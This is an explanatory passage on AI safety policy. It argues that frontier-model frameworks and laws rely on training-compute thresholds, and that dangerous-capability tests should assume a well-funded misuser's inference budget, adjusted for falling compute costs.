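No law or company framework appears to count high running costs as a safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which share elements such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for weights, and limits on deployment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that thresholds focus on capabilities because they are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than training compute.

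Cost enters some frameworks indirectly. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider it when they judge who could misuse the largest open models. Meta's earlier framework counted a threat only if nobody could already cause the same outcome at that scale and cost with existing tools. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that might lead to them. Under any such framework, an evaluator who assumes that misusers have little money could rate a model as safer without listing cost as a protection.

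Legal thresholds for AI models are mostly based on training. The European Commission describes the AI Act's threshold as a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 training operations and the developer's revenue. Neither law's threshold changes if a model is expensive to run.

Where European rules mention computing at inference, they treat it as a source of risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree that their risk assessments should cover the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

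Ord suggests two ways for thresholds to account for inference. Regulators could add a lower training threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to reason at length, though this would make a simple rule more complicated. They could also judge models by how they perform in tests with a large inference budget. The AI Act already lets European officials classify a model by its capabilities, but SB 53 has no such provision.

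### Testing with a misuser's budget

A pre-release test with a small computing budget can make a dangerous model look safe. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a position paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't find the absolute limit of a model's capabilities because the search would take too much computing and too many experiments. They write that developers increasingly ask the more practical question of what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

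Extra computing can improve a model's performance considerably. Goemans and colleagues cite results in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, with a new method of inference scaling. Someone who tested either model only without the extra computing would have underestimated it.

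According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code already requires signatories to use testing methods that match the abilities of potential misusers, for example by adjusting the computing spent on each task. Some companies report cyber tests with flexible token limits and biological tests that count the best of five attempts.

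"Potential misusers" is a broad group, so the tester has to decide how much money to assume they have. For an open release, the tester should assume the largest budget a plausible misuser could have. Anyone can download the weights, so the most determined and best-funded person who does so matters more than the average one.

RAND assigns major gangs and well-funded terrorists a budget of $1 million, which would let them spend $50,000 on each of 20 hard questions. Reflection's biology tests allowed only about 27 cents of output per call. Testing a model on 100 questions at $50,000 each would cost $5 million, which is within a leading company's budget but beyond a university's.

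Testers can often avoid most of this expense by raising the budget in steps. Trying all 100 questions at $5 each, then $50, then $500 would cost $55,500. If scores stop rising between the last two steps, spending more would probably add little. If they are still rising at $500, the developer has to test at higher budgets or estimate how scores would change. Goemans and colleagues think such forecasts are especially promising for inference scaling, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between the amount of computing and performance.

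The budget also needs a margin for the future, because the published weights stay the same while chips get about 30% cheaper each year. After five years, $1 million would buy about as much computing as $6 million does now, so a developer who wants a test to remain valid for that long should use six times the misuser's present budget.

Even this test can miss abilities that depend on methods nobody has invented yet. When a new method appears, a closed model's developer can test the model again and restrict access if necessary, but an open model's developer can only warn people. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model still limits what extra computing and better tools can achieve, and that most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as weaker models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level with them.

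Tests at several budgets would also let a developer measure the cost barrier instead of assuming it. If a model gave dangerous answers only above $100,000 a question, the developer could compare that price with RAND's budgets and estimate how many years it would take to fall to what a smaller group could afford.
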